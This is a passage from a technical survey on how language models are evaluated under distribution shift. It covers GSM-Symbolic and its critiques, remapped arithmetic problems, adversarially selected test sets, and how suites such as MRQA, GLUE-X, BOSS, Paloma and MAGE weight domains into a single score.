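Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that 100 original questions are too few to establish most of these drops. Gemma 2 9B's score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 79% and 92%, and its score on the redrawn questions, 79.1%, lies just inside that range. They compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for differences between proportions. The difference was not significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the redrawn questions, and one, the base version of Llama 3 8B, did significantly better.

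Two of these four results look unreliable for another reason, an apparent copying error. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B are reported with the same scores and standard deviations on the redrawn questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and tuned versions differ by 13 and 17 points on the original questions.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models as a group did worse, using one model from each of seven families. They found weak evidence of a drop, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

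In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school question will answer every version of it correctly, so a solver's results should hardly vary between versions of the same question. Ivanova and colleagues reply, in effect, that people and models both make arithmetic slips, and that these slips are not failures of reasoning.

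This argument does not affect the average risk, but the number of templates affects how precisely it can be estimated. The variance formula for sampling domains applies, with 100 templates in place of domains and 50 versions of each. If the 100 questions are a random sample of grade-school problems, Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation of 3.0 points between sets implies a standard error of about 2.8 points for its average over all such problems. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 100 templates.

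Fisher's test also has a weakness, because it treats the original and redrawn questions as unrelated samples even though each redrawn question shares a template with an original. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. Without correcting for the 20 tests, they found a significant change in eight models, which is more than Fisher's test found but still a minority.

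They also found that the redrawn questions contain larger numbers. They measured the load by summing the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so each extra digit adds about one. For the toy problem, the load rises from 5.1 in the original to 6.6 in the new version above. After they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed that the ranges in the toy template exclude the original numbers. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges around the original values. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. The gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct was only 0.8 points.

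Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked arithmetic and considered it an unlikely explanation. Of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the redrawn questions. But if errors are independent, a problem with four calculations has a 4.3% chance of going wrong at the first rate and a 6.6% chance at the second. That would account for roughly two of the eight points the model lost.

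If the drop comes from larger numbers, the new questions are harder, and the model would score the same on an unmodified set of equally hard questions. If it comes from the model's familiarity with the originals, its score on the originals was too high to begin with.

### An irrelevant remark

The drops in the last column of the table are too large to be explained by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to the problems that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse on such problems.

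The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the remarks were irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 to check them. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the remarks to be truly irrelevant. One rejected remark says that bags of a product weighed 8 kg each last season, which a reader might take as a hint about their current weight. On all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 problems whose remarks were judged irrelevant, it fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

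The original study tested the same version of GPT-4o, so better models can't explain the smaller drop. More likely, many of the remarks changed what a reasonable reader would answer, which makes the assumed correct answer doubtful. This conclusion is less certain because an accuracy near 95% on 117 problems has a margin of error of about four points, and because the checker, itself a language model, may have discarded precisely the remarks that mislead language models. A second checker kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, but the drops on those were not significant either.

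Evidence is mixed on how well newer models handle problems with redrawn numbers. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* regards its 2026 models as having mastered such problems.

### Numeric remapping

Writing templates by hand is slow. Barker and colleagues had GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, turn each question into a formula, propose new values and mark the words to replace. Ordinary code then computed the new answer and made the replacements. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. Here K is a single proposal per question from a language model instructed to keep the story plausible. Replacing "half" with "a fifth"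 shows that the categories are blurred, because Barker and colleagues elsewhere list such changes as a separate type of edit.

They used only questions that GPT-OSS had originally answered correctly and that passed automatic checks. This left 732 of 1,885 questions from GSM8K and 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular problems. The accuracies, in percent, are for all the original questions but only the remapped ones that remained.

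| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, remapped | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, remapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.35 | 74.18 | 94.47 | 98.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95 | 80.60 | 88.43 | 96.62 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25 | 87.84 | 95.94 | 98.81 |

Barker and colleagues measure each model's drop from 100%, which gives 25.8 points on GSM8K for Gemma 4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. But only GPT-OSS had answered all of these questions correctly in their original form. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions, so it can have solved at most 86.3% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. If the 732 remaining questions were typical of those 1,885, at least 13.7 of Gemma 4's 25.8 points would not be due to the new numbers. The 732 may be easier than average, since simple questions are easier to edit, in which case the remapping caused more of the drop.

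The effect of the selection is clearer on MAWPS. By the published measure, Gemma 4 lost 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.4, yet both scored higher on the remapped problems than on the full set of originals. Even GPT-OSS's drop can't be attributed entirely to the new numbers, because a model that got some answers right by luck would not get all of them right again, even with the same numbers. A second run on the original problems would have been a better baseline.

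### Items that a model got wrong

The remapping test uses questions that GPT-OSS answered correctly. Other test sets consist of items that a model got wrong. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people wrote inference problems to fool a current model, and the test set contains successful attempts that other people confirmed. AdvGLUE applies several kinds of attack to items from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and keeps altered items that models answered incorrectly.

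Averages over such items have an unusual meaning. Suppose models f and g each have an error rate of 10%, and a tester keeps only the items that g gets wrong. By construction, g scores 0%. The error rate of f on this set is

P(f and g both wrong) / P(g wrong).

If f also makes half of g's errors, its error rate on the set is 50%, and if the two models' errors are unrelated, it is 10%. The set therefore measures how many of g's errors a model shares. f appears far better than g on this set, even though the two models are equally good on the original distribution.

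Random typos and redrawn numbers come from a K that does not depend on any model, so an average over them estimates a definite risk, though not necessarily the one a developer needs. ANLI and AdvGLUE have no such K, and a later model can score well on them either because it is more accurate or because its mistakes differ from those of the models used to select the examples. They are still useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing models that were not used in the selection, but their scores do not estimate error rates in use.

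Li and colleagues distinguish fixed test sets, which testers usually score by accuracy, from attacks run anew on each model. Testers usually score these attacks by success rate, the share of texts for which the attack finds an edit that causes an error. Running a new attack on each model avoids favoring one model over another, but the success rate estimates adversarial risk and depends on how many edits the attacker may try.

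### Do made shifts predict natural ones?

Shifts made by the tester are easy to produce, but a model that withstands them may not do well on new sources, dialects and years, because an edit usually changes only one feature of the text. For example, training on misspelled reviews can teach a classifier to recognize "wodnerful" without teaching it anything about tweets.

The evidence for language is limited and mixed. Li and colleagues cite studies in which a method designed for one kind of shift also improved performance on others, and studies in which such a method reduced it. For example, removing training examples that a simple classifier can solve is meant to stop models from learning shortcuts, but in the studies they cite it lowered accuracy on ordinary test data and sometimes on out-of-distribution data too.

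Results don't always carry over from one tester-made shift to another. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, stronger models mostly cope with changes to the format and wording of 100 problems, but their performance collapses when the same problems are edited to have impossible premises, so that the right response is to decline to answer.

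The effect of one type of edit also doesn't carry over between data sets. After the numbers were remapped, GPT-OSS had an error rate of 12.2% on the GSM8K problems but only 1.2% on those from MAWPS. Gemma 4 did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K and better on MAWPS, as it had on the original questions. With only three models this could be chance, but it fits the explanation that scores on edited problems largely follow ordinary accuracy on the same kind of problem.

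A proper test of whether robustness to tester-made shifts predicts robustness to natural ones would compare many models of similar in-distribution accuracy on both kinds of shift. Miller and colleagues' question-answering experiment already provides the natural-shift scores. Running the same models on misspelled and reworded SQuAD questions would show whether the models whose scores drop least on the edited questions also drop least on Reddit and Amazon.

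## Benchmark suites and how they compute a score

A single test set measures the risk in one domain. To cover several domains, researchers bundle test sets into a suite, and anyone who wants one number for the whole suite has to weight them. If S_e(f) is the score of model f on test set e, most suite scores have the form

S(f) = Σ_e w_e S_e(f), with weights w_e that sum to 1.

Averaging over m test sets gives each a weight of 1/m, while averaging over all n examples gives a test set with n_e examples a weight of n_e/n. These weights take the place of Q in the average risk, but they usually reflect which data sets were available, not how often users send such texts. Some suites instead report the score of the worst group, and others don't combine the scores at all.

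### Separate scores for each pair of domains

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* uses seven data sets. Four contain the film, restaurant and product reviews described earlier. The others are STS-B, where a model rates how similar in meaning two sentences are; ReCoRD, a reading test on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail; and MNLI, an inference task with text from phone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations. Together they contain 22 domains. The researchers trained models on one domain, tested them on another and reported the score for each pair separately. A mean would have been hard to interpret, because some of the scores are accuracies and others are correlations.

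"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" compared thirteen models, from simple word counts to RoBERTa, a pretrained model from Facebook. On STS-B, an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, lost over 35% of its performance between image captions and video captions, while RoBERTa improved slightly. A BERT model trained on phone calls scored 81.4% on other phone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so its score barely changed. Larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT did not reduce the performance gap between two sets of film reviews.

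The researchers partly credit diverse pretraining data for the robustness of the newer models. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than the roughly 840 billion used for GloVe, an older set of word representations.

They also scored how well models detect unfamiliar text. The score is the share of familiar texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For models without pretraining, this share was close to 100% on newsgroup posts. Pretrained models always beat chance but still confused many familiar and unfamiliar texts.

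### An equal weight for each data set

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with a single ranking. The organizers converted 18 English question-answering data sets to the format of SQuAD, in which the answer is a stretch of the passage. Ten teams trained systems on six of these data sets, including SQuAD itself and others based on news articles, quiz questions and Google searches. The other twelve were used for testing. The teams received some development data for six of the test sets, which cover material such as biomedical abstracts, film plots and school exams. The remaining six, which include children's stories and lecture transcripts, stayed secret so that nobody could tune a system to them.

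The ranking used the mean F1 score over the twelve test sets. Most have about 1,500 questions, but the lecture transcripts and a set of biology passages have only about 220 each. One question from these small sets therefore counts about seven times as much as one from a typical set.

| System | Six training domains | Six test sets with development data | Six secret test sets | All twelve test sets |
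|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

Every system did better on the secret sets than on the ones with development data, so the secret sets were probably easier. Difficulty varied even more between individual data sets. The baseline scored 84.9 on questions generated from templates and 43.5 on DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. The best result on DROP was 61.5. The mean could easily have been ten points higher or lower with a different selection of twelve data sets.

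The choice of pretrained model mattered most, and the top three systems all used XLNet, which is newer than BERT. One team tried to make its model's internal representations the same for every training domain, which raised the score by 1.9 points with a small BERT but only 0.4 with a large one. Apple's team found that models trained on the two quiz data sets did relatively poorly on all the test sets, and that including fewer quiz questions in the pooled training data helped.

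Fisch and colleagues also tested whether the baseline merely lacked suitable training data. They fine-tuned it separately on the development questions for each of the six known test sets. Its mean score on them rose 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one, the template questions. They conclude that D-Net was a stronger model overall, which its higher score on the training domains also suggests.

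### An equal weight for each task

GLUE is a widely used set of language-understanding tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight of GLUE's tasks and adds 15 out-of-distribution test sets. The tasks are sentiment analysis, grammatical acceptability, sentence similarity, three kinds of inference and two kinds of paraphrase detection. For example, a model that learned sentiment from film reviews has to label reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online shop.

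The main score is the mean over tasks. The test sets range from about 4,000 examples to 4 million, and sentiment analysis has about three-quarters of all the examples, so a mean over examples would mostly measure sentiment analysis. In the mean over tasks, sentiment analysis counts for one eighth, as does grammatical acceptability, which has only one test set.

Of the 21 models Yang and colleagues tested, Google's pretrained ELECTRA-large had the highest mean score, 74.62, down from 89.18 on the original GLUE tasks. People who had seen only a few in-distribution examples scored 80.14, down from 87.10, but the human figures for three tasks were still provisional.

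Much of this human lead comes from grammatical acceptability, on which people scored 58.98 and ELECTRA-large scored 37.85. This task is scored with Matthews correlation, on which guessing gives about 0, while seven of the tasks use scales on which good models reach about 65 to 95. Without grammatical acceptability, the human lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3, and ELECTRA-large's lead over T5-large shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.4.

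Yang and colleagues also rank the models on each task and average the ranks, which avoids mixing scales. ELECTRA-large's mean rank was 2.13 and T5-large's was 2.38, so the two are almost level by this measure. But ranks ignore the size of the differences, so scoring far below another model on one task may worsen a model's mean rank no more than scoring slightly below it.

A third ranking orders models by the percentage of their in-distribution performance that they lose on shifted data. T5-small, with 61 million parameters, came fifth by this measure but twelfth by mean out-of-distribution score. This ranking has the same weakness as definitions of robustness that require a model to "maintain" its performance.

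### The worst group

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which supplied the camera and molecule data for quantile risk, also contains text. It focuses on shifts that occur in practice, which Stanford AI Lab divides into two types. Domain generalization means generalizing to new but related domains. In subpopulation shift, the test data come from a part of the training distribution, and the aim is to do well even on the worst part.

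CivilComments, a text data set, illustrates subpopulation shift. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the correct label is correlated with mentions of characteristics such as gender and race. This correlation can lead a model to make the same error as the classifiers that rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

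A worst-group score reveals such errors even when the group is too small to change the mean much. It is also noisier than the mean, because it can depend on a small number of comments.

WILDS's *Get started* page lists separate in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for Amazon reviews and for Py150, a collection of Python code, so a tester can measure the gap between ID and OOD performance within one kind of data. CivilComments has a single test set. The page also lists unlabelled data for Amazon and CivilComments, which developers could use for domain adaptation, but none for Py150.

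### How BOSS selects its data sets

Using existing data sets is convenient, but some pairs of training and test sets may hardly differ. This was the main complaint of Yuan and colleagues, whose experiment with reviews and tweets comes from their own suite, BOSS. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training set and three out-of-distribution test sets.

| Task | Training set | Out-of-distribution test sets |
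|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (sentences selected or written to fool models), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (comments altered by automatic attacks), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (text by GPT-3) |
| Natural language inference | MNLI (ten genres) | ANLI (written to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (text by GPT-3) |
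| Recognition of names | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA (written to fool models), NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with Google results) |

Yuan and colleagues chose datasets by three principles. The training set should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task properly. The test sets should come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training set and from each other. The shifts should be hard, as measured by how far a model's score falls.

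To compare meanings, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. If g(x) is the vector for text x, the center of data set A is

c_A = (1/|A|) Σ g(x), summed over all texts x in A,

and the similarity of A and B is 100 times the cosine of the angle between c_A and c_B. Identical centers score 100. SST and IMDb, two sets of film reviews that earlier work often used as a training and test pair, score 84.62. Amazon reviews and SemEval tweets score only 24.74.

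This measure works for finding near duplicates, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent is closer to Amazon (57.30) than Yelp is (49.22), yet it was by far the harder test for a model trained on Amazon. A center is only an average, so it doesn't show how varied a data set is. The calculation also ignores the labels, so it can't detect concept shift.

For sentiment, they started with seven data sets. Two had no neutral class and two were too small to train on, which left three. They chose Amazon as the training set because it covers a variety of products. They then trained T5-large on Amazon and tested it on every candidate. After discarding those too similar to Amazon, they prioritized the data set within each source where accuracy fell most.

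The resulting collection is difficult and mixes different kinds of shift. Four of the 15 test sets contain items that people or programs designed to make a model fail, and two contain text from GPT-3. The rest are closer to natural changes in where the text comes from.

### Five robustness methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues then tested five methods that earlier researchers had proposed for improving robustness:

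- EDA adds copies of the training texts with words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted.
- FreeLB makes small, harmful changes to the model's internal representation of the words during training.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain of each answer.
- Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard.
- The ensemble method trains the model alongside a second one that relies on shortcuts, so that the main model has less reason to learn them.

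They reported a separate score for each test set. The table averages these scores, weighting every test set equally. They applied EDA and the ensemble only to the three classification tasks (sentiment, toxicity and inference), so the last column covers only those tasks' nine test sets.

| Training method | Mean, 15 OOD test sets | Mean, 9 classification test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.3 | 55.5 |
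| FreeLB | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Label smoothing | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| Focal loss | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| EDA | not tested on all | 54.2 |
| Ensemble | not tested on all | 44.9 |

Plain fine-tuning averaged 88.1 on the five in-distribution test sets, so FreeLB's gain of 0.9 points recovers very little of the loss. FreeLB improved nine of the 15 scores and lowered six. Its largest gain was 6.1 points, on AdvCivil. But the paper reports two scores for plain fine-tuning on AdvCivil, 57.5 and 50.7, which differ by more than this gain. If they come from separate training runs, chance could explain FreeLB's lead.

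Two other results look like copying errors. EDA has the same four toxicity scores as plain fine-tuning, and the ensemble scores 17.79 on two inference sets. The ensemble's average is therefore uncertain, but the ensemble also did badly in-distribution, with only 50.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews against 90.9% for plain fine-tuning. None of this changes the main finding that plain fine-tuning is hard to beat, which agrees with the results for pooling on image benchmarks.

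### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

The differences were much bigger in the comparison with large language models. The table again shows averages of the published scores. The small fine-tuned models are T5 and, for names, DeBERTa, a pretrained model from Microsoft. The two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, received examples from the training set in the prompt.

| Test data | Small models, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
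|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, all tasks | 88.4 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| OOD, all tasks | 53.5 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| OOD, sentiment | 57.5 | 58.7 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| OOD, toxicity | 59.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| OOD, inference | 45.5 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| OOD, names | 54.2 | 46.6 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| OOD, question answering | 50.8 | 52.9 | 60.6 | 55.1 |

The small fine-tuned models lead by a wide margin in-distribution, but text-davinci-003 leads on four of the five tasks out-of-distribution. Sentiment accounts for almost half of its overall lead of 7.3 points. The small models remain ahead on the fifth task, recognizing names. Prompted models may have difficulty with this task partly because of the output format, since several scored close to zero on every set of names.

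The choice of test sets also affects the comparison, much as it does when a set is built from items that one model got wrong. Yuan and colleagues favored data sets on which their fine-tuned models did badly, so the prompted models' true advantage on new domains may be smaller than it appears in the table.

Examples from the training set helped text-davinci-003 on most test sets but did not help T5-3B, which scored the same with and without them on four of the tasks. Examples from the test domain usually helped no more than those from the training set. Question answering was an exception, perhaps because the required answer length varies between data sets. On NewsQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.4 with SQuAD examples and 56.6 with NewsQA examples.

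### Averaging the next-word loss

The tasks in these suites need labelled answers, which limits the number of domains. Predicting the next word needs only text, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) could cover 546 domains of English text and computer code from 16 sources. The domains include academic fields, Wikipedia topics, 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages, and tweets in African-American and white-aligned English.

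The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The risk R_e(f) is the mean of this loss in domain e, and the perplexity of the domain is exp(R_e(f)). Magnusson and colleagues combine the domains in two ways:

ordinary perplexity = exp(Σ_e w_e R_e(f)), where w_e is the domain's share of the tokens,

macro-averaged perplexity = (1/m) Σ_e exp(R_e(f)), for m domains.

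The logarithm of the ordinary perplexity is an average risk in which Q is each domain's share of the tokens. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens in each test set, so their weights are roughly equal. The macro average gives every domain exactly the same weight, but it averages perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so one domain with a very high loss can dominate the result.

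A very high perplexity in one domain can dominate the macro average, which is the mean of the domain perplexities. A model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers. If its perplexity were 20 in each of the six other domains from the same source, the macro average would be about 55,900, but averaging the losses and then taking the exponential would give about 82. Both methods give the seven domains equal weight. The average loss matches the definition of average risk, though the macro average is useful for finding failures.

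The C4 model was one of six that Magnusson and colleagues trained to compare sources of pretraining data. They trained each billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, after removing documents that shared a paragraph with the test data. They could not filter for overlap with the code test data this way, because code consists of short lines that often recur. Three models were trained only on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and the other three were also trained on sources such as books, academic papers and Wikipedia. The Common Crawl models had higher ordinary perplexity and far more extreme failures. One of them reached a perplexity of 21,652 on code in Max, a programming language for music.

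Some of these failures have little to do with the subject of the text. Magnusson and colleagues found that the same model that failed on arXiv had a perplexity of only 14 on a different collection of academic papers. The arXiv files contain a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and filters for "natural" text tend to remove LaTeX from web data. Datasets with the same domain label, such as "academic papers", can therefore differ greatly in format.

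The weights also depend on many choices. Academic fields from one source make up 167 of the 546 domains, or 31%, only because that source has detailed subject labels. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that they count each domain separately even though some overlap. Common Crawl has far less weight in the suite than in most pretraining data. This favors models trained on a wider mixture, which is appropriate for a test of versatility but not necessarily for predicting performance on users' texts.

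Perplexity also differs from the loss that most users care about. About 5% of the strings in the vocabulary account for roughly half of the total loss because they are common. In a preliminary check, lower perplexity on some sources went with better performance on certain tasks, but lower perplexity on other sources went with worse performance. Paloma is the closest of these suites to an average over domains, but it averages the quality of next-word prediction rather than the quality of answers.

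### Leaving one domain out

Most of these suites have fixed training and test sets. Leave-one-domain-out testing uses every domain for both. With m domains, the tester trains m models, each on all the domains but one, and tests each model on the domain it did not see. If f₋ₑ is the model trained without domain e, the estimate of the average risk is

(1/m) Σ_e R̂_e(f₋ₑ),

where R̂_e is the measured risk. Holding out whole domains avoids the optimism that Li and colleagues found in ordinary held-out examples, but the m scores belong to m different models. Their mean describes a training method with m − 1 domains, while a developer would normally go on to train a final model on all m.

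Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this protocol in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* to test programs that tell human writing from AI writing. Their data set, MAGE, has ten domains, including news summaries, restaurant reviews and short stories, with text from 27 language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on nine domains at a time. Text from the same 27 models appeared in training and testing, so only the domain changed.

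Two metrics measure the detector's performance. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. The other is the share of AI texts that the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. In-distribution, AUROC was 0.982 and the detector caught 80.1% of AI texts. Averaged over the ten held-out domains, AUROC was still 0.934, but the share caught fell to 58.8%. Across those domains, the share ranged from 86.6% on arguments from an online debating forum to 27.4% on news summaries.

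Even these figures overstate the detectors' performance, because they allow a different threshold in each domain, and finding that threshold takes human texts from the new domain. Shen and colleagues looked at the raw probabilities and found that the detectors rated 60.4% of human texts from unseen domains as at least 95% likely to be AI writing. Almost all the predictions were very confident, and 31% of the confident ones were wrong. Every domain supplied the same number of texts, so 31% is close to the average risk with equal weights and a 0-or-1 loss.

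They then gave each detector ten labelled examples of human writing and ten of AI writing from the new domain. They also tried combining the original detector with the adapted one.

| Detector | Mean share of AI texts caught (%) | Share caught in the worst domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 27.4 |
| Adapted with 20 examples | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Combination of both | 69.0 | 42.0 |

The combination has the best mean, but the adapted detector does slightly better in the worst domain. Both improvements come from domain adaptation, not domain generalization.

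The result also depends on how much the ten domains differ from those where the detector is later used. Shen and colleagues ran a harder test, training on one benchmark and testing on another, which can change both the type of text and the language models that wrote it. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of AI texts in-distribution but only 3.4% on MAGE. Transfer was better for a detector trained on MAGE, which caught 89.6% on HC3, a set of answers by people and ChatGPT. This may be partly because both data sets include answers from the same Reddit forum.

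### The suites side by side

The table lists the kinds of shift in each suite and how its creators combine the results.

| Suite | Kinds of shift | OOD domains | Weighting | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* | Source, topic, style | 22 domains, in training and test pairs | None | Accuracy, exact match or correlation for each pair |
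| MRQA 2019 | Source of passages and questions | 12 | Equal for each data set | Mean F1 |
| WILDS, CivilComments | Groups mentioned in comments | Groups within the training distribution | Worst group only | Worst-group performance |
| GLUE-X | Mostly source, with one challenge set | 15 | Equal for each task | Mean score, mean rank and relative drop |
| BOSS | Source, attacks, generated text | 15 | None | Accuracy or F1 for each test set |
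| Paloma | Source, topic, dialect, programming language | 546 domains, some of them in-distribution | By tokens, or equal for each domain | Perplexity |
| MAGE, leave-one-domain-out | Type of text | 10, each held out once | Equal for each domain | Mean AUROC and mean share caught at 1% false alarms |

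## Does a benchmark score estimate the average risk?

MRQA and GLUE-X report a mean over test sets, and it is tempting to read such a mean as a forecast of how a model will do on the next kind of text it meets. If the scores are accuracies, this means treating one minus the mean as an estimate of the average risk R_Q(f). That reading rests on four premises:

- the data sets are random draws from Q;
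- their weights match Q;
- there are enough of them;
- their scores are comparable.

BOSS is a good test case because its paper reports results for the rejected data sets as well as the selected ones.

### How testers choose the data sets

Yuan and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model on every candidate test set before choosing three per task. For sentiment, the model was the T5-large classifier trained on Amazon reviews.

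| Candidate | Texts | Classes | Accuracy (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Amazon reviews | 2 | 95.63 | no |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 92.69 | no |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3 | 89.25 | no |
| SST | Film reviews | 3 | 75.16 | yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 49.90 | yes |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to fool models | 3 | 47.38 | yes |

BOSS contains the three lowest-scoring of the six candidate sets. Mean accuracy is 57.5% on those three and 75.0% on all six, so the estimated average risk is 42.5% or 25.0%, respectively. Two of the rejected sets, DSC and IMDb, are arguably not fair comparisons. Both are easier because they have no neutral class, and DSC comes from Amazon, so it is hardly a new domain. But the four sets with three classes still have a mean accuracy of 65.4%, about eight points above that of the chosen three.

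The other four tasks show the same pattern.

| Task | Mean of the 3 chosen sets | Mean of all candidates | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 57.5 | 75.0 | 6 |
| Toxicity detection | 63.4 | 72.3 | 7 |
| Natural language inference | 45.5 | 62.9 | 7 |
| Recognition of names | 54.2 | 57.3 | 4 |
| Question answering | 50.8 | 64.7 | 7 |

Yuan and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would stay difficult as models improved, so it made sense to prefer data sets with large drops. But the mean score on data sets chosen partly for their low scores will generally be lower than the mean score on the pool they came from.

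The pool is not a random sample from Q either. Yuan and colleagues gathered public data sets from three websites. For sentiment, they left out data sets released before 2010, reasoning that pretrained models had largely solved them. Researchers also tend to publish data sets about problems they find difficult or interesting. Neither the 75.0% nor the 57.5% is therefore an estimate of performance on Q.

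### Wrong weights

Equal weights reverse the ranking of classifiers A and B, with average risks of 20.0% and 18.0% instead of 13.5% and 16.2%. If a suite uses weights w_e, the resulting error is

Σ_e (w_e − Q(e)) R_e(f),

and no amount of test data reduces it. The error can't exceed the share of weight in the wrong place times the gap between the model's highest and lowest risk. In the example, equal weighting moves 20% of the weight from the two kinds of review to tweets and dialect posts. A's risks range from 5% to 45%, so its error could be up to 8 points, and it is 6.5. B's risks span only 11 points, so its error could be at most 2.2 points, and it is 1.8. A model with the same risk in every domain would get the correct score with any weights.

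BOSS includes at most one data set from each source of text. This avoids near duplicates, but an equally weighted mean then counts tweets as much as film reviews, regardless of how often users send each. If testers knew Q, they could fix this by changing the weights, but that wouldn't account for a domain without a test set, because it has no score to weight.

### Why more examples cannot replace more domains

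Even a tester who draws m domains independently from Q, and labels n examples in each, gets an imprecise estimate if m is small. The variance formula for sampling domains follows from splitting the error in one domain into two parts:

R̂_e − R_Q = (R_e − R_Q) + (R̂_e − R_e).

The first bracket is the difference between this domain and the average domain. Over many draws from Q it averages zero, and its variance is τ². The second bracket is the luck of which examples the tester happened to label. It averages zero within every domain, and its variance is σ_e²/n, where σ_e² is the variance of the loss on one example. Since the second bracket averages zero whatever the domain, the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If σ² is the average of σ_e² over Q, the measured risk in one randomly drawn domain has variance τ² + σ²/n. Averaging over m independent domains divides this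 by m:

Var = τ²/m + σ²/(mn).

More examples per domain reduce only the second term. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) splits the variance of multilingual leaderboard scores in the same way, with languages in place of domains.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic problems with redrawn numbers. A small Qwen mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. The sets differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

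| Templates | Versions of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | 95% intervals that contained the true score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51 |
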